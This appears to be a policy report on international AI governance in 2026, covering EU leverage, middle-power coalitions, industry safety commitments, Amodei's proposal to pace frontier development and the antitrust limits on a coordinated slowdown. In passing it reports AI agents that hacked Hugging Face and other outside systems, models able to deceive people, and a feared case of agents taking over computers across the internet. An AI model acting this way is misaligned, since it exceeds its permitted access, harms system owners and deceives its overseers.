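The EU has more legal power over frontier companies than any of these forums, because the AI Act applies to any developer that sells in the EU. Its influence on other governments is weaker. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the "Brussels effect", in which other countries copy EU rules, has yet to appear in AI. Many countries that might have copied them have instead turned away from strict regulation or towards deals with the United States or China. Companies have been easier to influence. Most of the large American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice.

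Europe is in a weak position because it needs what these companies sell. In 2026 the United States briefly used export controls to block foreign access to Anthropic's models. According to Tanner and colleagues, many members of Pax Silica now want assurances that they will keep their access. A government that wants such assurances will hesitate before threatening to remove an American model from its market.

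European leaders are trying to reduce this dependence. At a conference in Paris in early December, eight companies, including ASML and Mistral, promised joint projects such as new computing capacity. Another 80 companies presented projects worth more than €3 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Five American companies will probably spend more than 200 times as much, over $700 billion, on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*.

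Europe also does not fully control the sale of ASML's chipmaking machines, which both rivals need. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that a bill in the American Congress would further restrict what ASML can sell and service in China, and that the Netherlands and France oppose it. ASML earns only 1% of its revenue in Europe, so Europe would badly hurt the company by withholding its machines.

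### Empire, coalition or mediator?

CERRE advises the EU against trying to become a third "digital empire", with its own large AI companies and a government that directs them. Europe is behind in computing power, chips and leading talent, and no EU institution can steer industry as Washington and Beijing do.

The alternative is a coalition with "middle powers" such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore. They share most of the EU's aims, though they prefer guidance to legislation. The EU would contribute its large market and its competition law. CERRE also wants the coalition to spread power among more AI companies, partly by supporting open-weight models.

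Others have proposed similar coalitions. In *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and why this has become a global necessity*, Emerson (2026) wants the EU to play a major part in one that would restore international rules more generally. CFG's *AI preparedness* adds South Korea and India to the list of partners and suggests promoting the Code of Practice as a minimum standard worldwide. It also proposes a "CERN for AI", a jointly run laboratory named after the European centre for particle physics.

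Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* explains that a country that adopts American or Chinese systems may become dependent on them, while one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. Countries might avoid both risks by pooling resources, but given the spending figures, a coalition is unlikely to match the leading American companies soon.

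A coalition on rules is more realistic, but its likely members are already close to Washington. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India all signed the San Francisco Declaration, and Chatham House thinks that worry about access has made middle powers less willing to accept strict rules. Another problem is that CERRE's goal of spreading private power could make the most dangerous systems harder to supervise, since there would be more firms to watch. More competition among companies that use existing models would be less risky than more frontier developers.

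Coalition members could begin by recognising each other's evaluations. If the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan all accepted the same outside report on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer would pay for one evaluation instead of four. That would give it a commercial reason to take part even if the US government required nothing.

Europe is not well placed to mediate between the United States and China. The two countries already talk directly, and neither has asked for a go-between. The EU belongs to Pax Silica, which China distrusts, and American officials and executives regularly attack the EU's technology rules. At the G20 meeting in September, Elon Musk said that EU policy "inhibits progress", according to The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*.

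The EU can still help the United States and China in less visible ways. Officials from the two countries still have to define an AI incident, and they could borrow from the categories in the EU's Code of Practice without involving the EU.

American and Chinese frontier developers can also have the same legal duties and supervisor in the European market. If DeepSeek and OpenAI both had to give the AI Office a safety report, European officials could compare the two companies' practices in a way that American and Chinese officials cannot. This depends on Chinese developers choosing to sell in Europe, and on the AI Office being willing to use its new powers against both American and Chinese companies.

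### Wait for a crisis or build networks?

Chatham House doubts that any of this will lead to binding rules in normal times, and argues that serious international governance may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse politically than cooperating. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from a treaty. China will not let outsiders examine confidential model weights. International bodies cannot enforce their decisions, and companies have far more money and expertise than their regulators. When Britain founded its testing institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

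Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, are more hopeful about the existing patchwork. They think one world regulator would be premature, because AI changes quickly and no single body could understand all of it. Overlapping groups can try different approaches, and if one fails, the others can carry on. Their model is the internet, whose technical rules come from a loose collection of organisations with little government involvement. They admit that this system also let harmful content spread and left security problems for engineers to fix later.

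The internet is an imperfect comparison because a network operator that ignores the common technical rules cuts itself off from everyone else, while an AI developer that ignores a safety standard loses nothing unless a government or a customer insists on it. International forums are therefore better at producing methods than at getting companies to use them.

Events in 2026 support part of Chatham House's argument. Concern about Mythos, and about models that got into outside systems, led to the American executive order, the renewed talks with China and the White House Accord. Burnham proposed his Compact days after a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which he believes AI tools made possible. Governments acted without a catastrophe, but all the resulting measures are voluntary or still proposals, so binding rules might require something worse than these events.

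A crisis would not provide the rules by itself, though. Burnham could promise draft standards within weeks because the AI Security Institute had spent three years learning to test models. Governments without such a body would have to improvise or rely on what companies told them. This is the best argument for keeping the networks even if they bind nobody now.

The most serious gap is China's absence from the technical work. Kerry and colleagues accept that a wider group will find less common ground. Members would not want to show Chinese officials their most sensitive tests, but they could invite Chinese testers to repeat the first exercise, which used public benchmarks and a freely downloadable model. If a dangerous incident later forced the two governments to compare results, each side's experts would at least know how the other measures.

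## What can companies agree among themselves?

Frontier companies have made a few agreements without waiting for governments. The main American developers warn each other about threats, and 20 companies in North America, Europe and Asia have promised to publish safety rules for their own models. No group of companies has agreed to slow down, although the leaders of four American rivals said in September 2026 that the industry should.

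### Warnings between American rivals

Four American companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as an industry body for the safety of frontier models. Amazon and Meta, also American, joined in 2024.

In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. The companies' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what it should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that the capabilities covered are those that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or offensive hacking. If criminals found a way to make one company's model write malicious software, that company could describe the method to the others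 before the criminals tried it on their models.

Such an exchange needs little trust, because each member gains from the warnings and reveals few commercial secrets. It is also voluntary, so a member can keep an embarrassing weakness to itself. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting, which involves a formal notification. Companies may also brief governments informally, on terms both sides accept.

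Chinese developers have little reason to trust the Forum. According to The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*, its members have also used it to exchange information about Chinese companies that copy their models.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The widest agreement among companies is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Four more joined later. The 20 include most of the large American developers, Mistral of France, and three Chinese companies: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not join.

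Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to define what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. It also promised not to develop or release any model it could not keep below it. But each company decides for itself what is intolerable and whether a model has reached that point.

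Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025. None was Chinese, and Mistral was not among them. The only text signed by companies from the United States, China and the European Union therefore led mainly American companies to publish rules.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so the weaker companies could improve a good deal by adopting their competitors' practices.

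These scores measure what the frameworks contain, not how companies behave. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring behaviour in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping an earlier set of eight promises, obtained by American officials in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, which is a limit of any study based on public information.

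### Contacts between American and Chinese companies

There is little public record of direct contact between American and Chinese developers on safety. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian company, had met Chinese experts, including people from Tsinghua University, in Geneva in July and October 2023. These were Track 2 talks, in which experts or business people meet without officially representing their governments.

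Apart from the Seoul commitments, no American and Chinese frontier companies are known to have made a safety agreement with each other. The 17 Chinese companies that made their own commitments in December 2024 have no known arrangement for comparing their test results with those of American companies.

### Three requests at the G7

On 17 June 2026, leaders of the main American AI companies had lunch with the heads of the G7 governments in Évian. Axios' *New global order* reports what three of them asked for.

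Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body, led by the United States, that would work closely with other democracies. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing, publish impartial analysis of what models can do, and give governments a place to cooperate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", by which he meant that democracies should act together against authoritarian governments.

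Altman's wording left the most room for including China, since standards could hardly be globally accepted if Beijing rejected them. Amodei's coalition would exclude China. All three wanted democracies to remain ahead in AI, so even Altman's forum would not have been neutral between the United States and China.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the American communications regulator, thinks governments should accept the offer but change its terms. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he argues that companies have a legitimate concern about following different rules in each country, which a common standard would address. Companies already write technical standards together, such as those for how AI agents communicate. But these standards specify how products work and seldom cover their effects on the people who depend on them.

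Wheeler therefore wants standards for companies' behaviour too. These standards might require a company to let other developers connect to its systems, or to accept audits of its conduct. Civil society groups would help write them, governments would oversee the process, and companies would have to comply. He points to international rules on bank capital, which national regulators enforce.

His case for enforcement fits the evidence from Seoul, where companies that missed the deadline for a framework faced no penalty. But most of his examples concern competition, not dangerous capabilities. His suggestion to give smaller developers easier access to computing power could help the market, but it could also add to the number of companies to supervise.

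### The workers' petition

In late July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the frontier companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures on 29 July and later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories worked at nearly a dozen companies and included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence lab.

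They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, in case AI systems that automate AI research improve faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the petition partly because it would create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. That makes sense if the race is a stag hunt, because over a thousand signatures from employees of rival companies give each company more reason to trust the others. But employees cannot commit their employers, and trust would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

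Critics questioned the signatories' sincerity. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, replied that it was their company and they "could just stop". That criticism is fair to the chief executives, who have that power, but less fair to the other employees who signed. If one company paused, its competitors could also continue, which was the problem the petition was meant to solve.

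### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. They would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

He gives two reasons. The first is that since about the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing much faster because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, which did little damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though this is his own estimate rather than a test result.

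Amodei also says he did not support a pause in 2023 because models at that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Current models do both. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

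1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, and Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

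The third step is less friendly to China than it sounds. Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026) quotes him as expecting such measures to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years.

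An example with invented figures shows why he combines a slowdown with restrictions. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and slow down so that a year's progress takes two. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they gain 12 months on the Americans and finish four months ahead. If restrictions cut Chinese progress by a third, Chinese developers make 16 months' progress in those two years, and the Americans finish four months ahead. The second step is therefore much easier for American companies to accept if somebody else slows their Chinese competitors.

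### How the other companies answered

The four largest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, but he saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold while it added safeguards. These pauses are better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to slow down than Altman's endorsement, because they delayed its work. They also show that a company can stop training for a few weeks without an agreement, but not that it would stop for a year.

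Elon Musk of xAI wrote only that "Dario is right". He had suggested in July that competitors review each other's models before release (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Rivals have the expertise for such reviews and a motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate those faults and to learn how the model works. Musk also had a business interest in supporting Amodei, because Anthropic rents data centre capacity from him, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

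Hassabis called the plan the "right path forward" and connected it to his own proposal, developed in a July essay. The standards body would now test frontier models before release. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported independent auditors, but said that a handful of organisations must not control AI and that open-weight models needed room to thrive.

The proposals differ most on who would be in charge and on what they offer China:

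| Proposal | Who would set or check the rules | China's place |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, June and July | A US-led standards body | Outside; the body would work with democracies |
| Altman, June | An international forum | Possible, if standards are to be accepted globally |
| Amodei, June | Democracies acting together | Outside |
| Workers' petition, July | An international effort with American support | Not specified |
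| Musk, July | Competing companies | Not specified |
| Amodei, September | Evaluators and companies first, then governments | Included in the last step, but under tighter export controls |

### Capture and cartels

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but doubts that companies should design their own supervision. He argues that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

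Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks are legally required to admit supervisors and face large fines if they resist. Anthropic could withdraw its invitation to the evaluators. Karpf also asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator doing similar work in the same office for a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. He expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's accounting fraud.

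The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a broader economic objection. Companies in a race have to keep spending on larger training runs, but if they all slowed down together, each could spend less without fear of being overtaken. That would suit OpenAI and xAI, which are both losing money. New rules would also cost a start-up proportionately more than an established company. Even coordination with China would help American companies, by restraining the cheap open-weight models that compete with their products.

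This objection has merit, because companies that meet to delay a risky model could also agree to protect one another's profits. But the risk from AI could still be real, and a slowdown could still reduce it. The harm to start-ups would depend on the threshold at which the rules applied. Amodei wrote of regulating American frontier companies, and a high threshold would exempt most new companies. Developers of open-weight models would be harder to reassure, because they cannot withdraw a model after release.

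Anthropic has answered some of the criticism. According to Willison, the company says it has never called for a ban on open-weight models. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking to capture its regulators. He prefers binding regulation to a private agreement because regulation would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. That answers the charge that he wants the industry to govern itself, but not Karpf's complaint that Anthropic favours rules it already follows.

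### Refusals in Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days. He said "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. The White House Accord, which he and the company leaders signed two weeks later, covers monitoring and audits but does not limit the speed of AI development. The second step of Amodei's plan therefore lost the government support he had said parts of it would need.

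Chinese reactions varied by speaker. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave the official response. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance and serve nobody's interest, and he called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

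The harsher description of the plan as a "Cold War playbook" comes from a 13 September editorial in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, not from the ministry. The editorial accepts that rapid progress in AI has brought safety risks, including loss of control, and that these are a problem for all of humanity. It objects that Amodei would first cut China off from chips to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown, on conditions. It argues that leaving out one of the world's largest suppliers of AI would make the slowdown pointless.

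Researchers quoted by People's Daily Online said Anthropic also had a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said the company wanted to protect itself from Chinese open-weight models, which compete with its own on cost and performance. Conservative critics in America made much the same point.

The editorial's argument about timing is worth taking seriously, because a Chinese government that expects to negotiate from a weaker position later has good reason to build its own chips now and put off talks about limits. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei himself says pacing AI development worldwide will require cooperation with China. But an American company that slowed down first, without restrictions on China or a way to verify what Chinese developers were doing, would be relying entirely on their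 goodwill.

### From private promise to proposed law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, turns from agreements between companies to legislation. He outlines a law based on five principles:

- companies assess the risks of their models;
- they test the models and undergo audits;
- evaluators work inside the companies;
- speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement;
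- the law paces the frontier as a whole.

By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei says the company has taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

He also describes how companies can influence each other without an agreement, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, competitors become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

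This could explain why OpenAI followed Anthropic on evaluators within a day, at least with a promise. The method suits practices that are visible and fairly cheap. It is less likely to work for a slowdown, because a company that holds back a better model loses customers to one that doesn't, and too few recruits or customers would reward its restraint to make up for the loss.

An American law would solve that problem among American companies but would not bind Chinese developers. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, a group of democracies is too narrow to govern them. It proposes a UN process on verification, with a prominent role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks, and a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would have wider legitimacy, but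 the United States and China would have to give it access to their companies, and neither has offered to. Amodei's November plan still calls for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", a combination the Global Times rejected in September.

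## Does competition law forbid AI companies to coordinate?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, lets rival AI companies warn each other about dangers and, with some care, share safety tests. But an agreement to slow down would probably be illegal in the United States, the European Union and China unless a government required it, even if every company that joined sincerely feared a disaster.

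Competition law protects customers from rivals who stop competing. If four developers agree to release weaker models than they could, their customers cannot switch to a better model from another of the four. A safety agreement could therefore have the same terms as a cartel agreement.

### Three laws against the same thing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal in themselves ("per se"), without considering any justification.

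Safety is a weak defence under either approach. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. An agreement is exempt if the companies prove that it brings technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. China's Anti-Monopoly Law has a similar structure, with a ban in Article 17 and exemptions in Article 20.

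| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wording closest to a slowdown** | Limits on output, under court rulings | Limits on "technical development" | Restrictions on developing new technology or products |
| **Possible justification** | Benefits to competition, unless the agreement is illegal per se | The four conditions | Listed aims, such as common standards or the public interest, usually with proof that competition survives and consumers benefit |
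| **Main penalties** | Triple damages to private plaintiffs; criminal fines and prison | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover | 1–10% of the previous year's sales |

Europe's maximum fine for joining a cartel is higher than any fine in the AI Act. A company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €2 billion, compared with up to €600 million for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

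### Sharing a security flaw

If a developer discovers a series of prompts that makes several companies' models write malicious software, it can send the details to its rivals with little legal risk anywhere, because the message contains nothing about prices, customers or future products. In 2014 the two American antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for AI, but not for talks about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

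The danger is that the conversation moves on to commercial plans. If an engineer adds that the flaw will delay the company's next model until March, competitors could use that to plan their own releases. In the EU, a single exchange of such plans can violate competition law. In the United States, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief said in April that his division monitored information-sharing among AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

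### Adopting a common test

A shared safety test carries more risk, because whoever designs it can influence which products reach the market. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter essay, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also affects when a competitor's model can clear it. For instance, a test might require developers to monitor every user. Companies that run models on their own servers could pass, but developers of open-weight models could not, however safe their models were.

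Something similar happened in the 1980s, when American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of its model code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the antitrust laws applied to the manufacturers' conduct.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, companies that write a standard together face less legal risk if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, no company has to follow the standard, and everyone has access to it on fair terms. Chinese law lists common standards among the aims that can justify an agreement. A test that meets these conditions would probably be legal, as long as each company decides for itself what to do with the results.

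Legal uncertainty may still discourage AI companies from collaborating on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators.

### Capping the pace

Suppose the four largest American developers agreed that no new model may beat its predecessor by more than 10% on a shared benchmark in any six-month period. The agreement would limit the quality of what they sell, and an American court could treat it as an output restriction that is illegal per se. In Europe and China, it would come close to conduct that competition law explicitly prohibits.

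The European Commission has already punished an agreement of this kind. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do better. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other cooperation, such as standardizing the filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

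The companies could argue that AI is different because most of the people a disaster would harm are not parties to any sale. Felstead thinks a court might view a monitored pause more favorably if it began only when a model failed a test. Under the European exemption, the Commission can count benefits to society when the people who benefit are largely the same as the customers who lose out, which is plausible for a product with over a billion users. The companies would still have to prove that they could not have achieved the same safety by slowing down separately.

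The legal risk also depends on how the pause works. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each developer decides alone whether to pause, the risk is low, because section 1 requires an agreement. If they sign a contract to pause together, the risk is high. In an intermediate version, each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This version is easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.

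Commitment, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of repeated games. They would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were, so the agreements most likely to work face the greatest legal risk.

### When a government encourages, supervises or orders

Official approval does not by itself protect companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court reinstated the price-fixing convictions of a group of oil companies, even though they said officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. The signatories of the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the president's signature alone therefore does not give them immunity.

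Formal government supervision can protect companies that coordinate. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the American government sponsor "voluntary agreements" between competitors. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and officials oversee the meetings. Companies that stay within the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including those brought by private parties.

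The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. That agreement aimed to increase supply, while a cap on AI would restrict it. The law also requires a link to national defence, which would be easier to show for a plan to protect power grids from AI agents than for a general speed limit on AI.

A legal order removes most of the competition law problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a certain level of capability, the companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. Similarly, in EU law, Article 101 does not apply when a law leaves companies no room to compete, but it does apply when the law merely encourages them to cooperate. China's State Council, the central government's cabinet, can add exemptions to competition law, so Beijing could probably authorise a slowdown among Chinese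 companies more easily than Washington or Brussels could.

### The waiver dispute

When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, he acknowledged that some of the coordination would be "legally challenging". He asked the American government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), but Altman saw no need to wait for one.

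Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He compared this to cooperation between airlines. The two positions are compatible, because companies can warn each other, develop tests and give outside evaluators access without a waiver, but would have good reason to want one before agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI.

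Antitrust officials were unenthusiastic. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the companies were asking for barriers to entry, which sounded like "moat digging". He was concerned that regulation would keep new companies out while an exemption let the existing ones cooperate.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He offered a meeting to any frontier company with a concern, but said on 17 September that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. However, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations.

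### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) in a federal court in California. The four want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other three leaders endorsed it, the companies agreed to slow down, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They argue that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

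The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). But they cite the July petition by AI employees as evidence that the companies began talking months before the essay. The petition is weak evidence of that, because employees rather than companies signed it and it asked for government help.

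The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving that the companies made an agreement. American courts require more than similar behaviour, and four executives who each support a slower pace in public have not necessarily promised each other anything. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work may be more useful to the plaintiffs, depending on what the companies discussed. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, which is hard because nobody knows how good the models would otherwise have been.

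The possible cost is still large enough to worry a company's lawyers. Suppose a court found that an illegal slowdown had reduced the value of 10 million subscriptions by $1 a month for a year. The damages would be $120 million, which the law would triple to $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect the whole amount from any one of the companies.

So far, the dispute in the case has been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move the claims against it from court to arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in late October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). The judge refused to let the company separate itself, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026). That ruling does not decide whether there was an illegal agreement.

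### Alternatives to a waiver

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

One expert warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that agencies could legally weigh safety against a loss of competition, given the Supreme Court's decision on the engineers. A third preferred direct regulation of AI, saying that the developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. The published answers are few and anonymous, so they are better evidence of which arguments specialists find persuasive than of opinion across the profession.

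General guidance would be the quickest remedy, but companies have had no such guidance on working with competitors since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and were still working on them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Woodward has said the government may also update the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI.

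Companies with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it expects to challenge the plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. These procedures suit a plan for a common test, because the companies can describe exactly who takes part and what they share. They would be less useful for an agreement to limit how fast companies develop AI, which the department might refuse to approve. Neither guidance nor a letter stops subscribers or state attorneys general from suing, though a judge may find the agencies' view persuasive.

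Congress could give companies firmer protection from competition law. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy their models. Their proposal would protect information sharing, which is already the legally safest form of coordination.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. It does not cover agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary, reviewable limits when a model shows a specific danger. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that a court would view a promise to slow down very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets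 its own timetable.

### Why an American waiver stops at the border

A waiver of American antitrust law would remove one of several legal risks. In the 1980s, American wood pulp exporters had an exemption from that law for joint export sales. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1988 that European competition law could still apply to them, because they had carried out their price agreement in Europe. American law allowed them to cooperate but did not require it, so they could have obeyed both laws. The same reasoning would apply to AI companies that relied on an American waiver to agree on limits to the models they sold in Europe.

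An American order would be a stronger defence, but not a certain one. Chinese makers of vitamin C used a similar defence in an American court after American buyers sued them in 2005 for fixing prices and limiting exports. They argued that Chinese law had required them to do so, and China's commerce ministry supported them. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that American judges did not have to accept the ministry's account of Chinese law as conclusive. The companies did not win until 2021.

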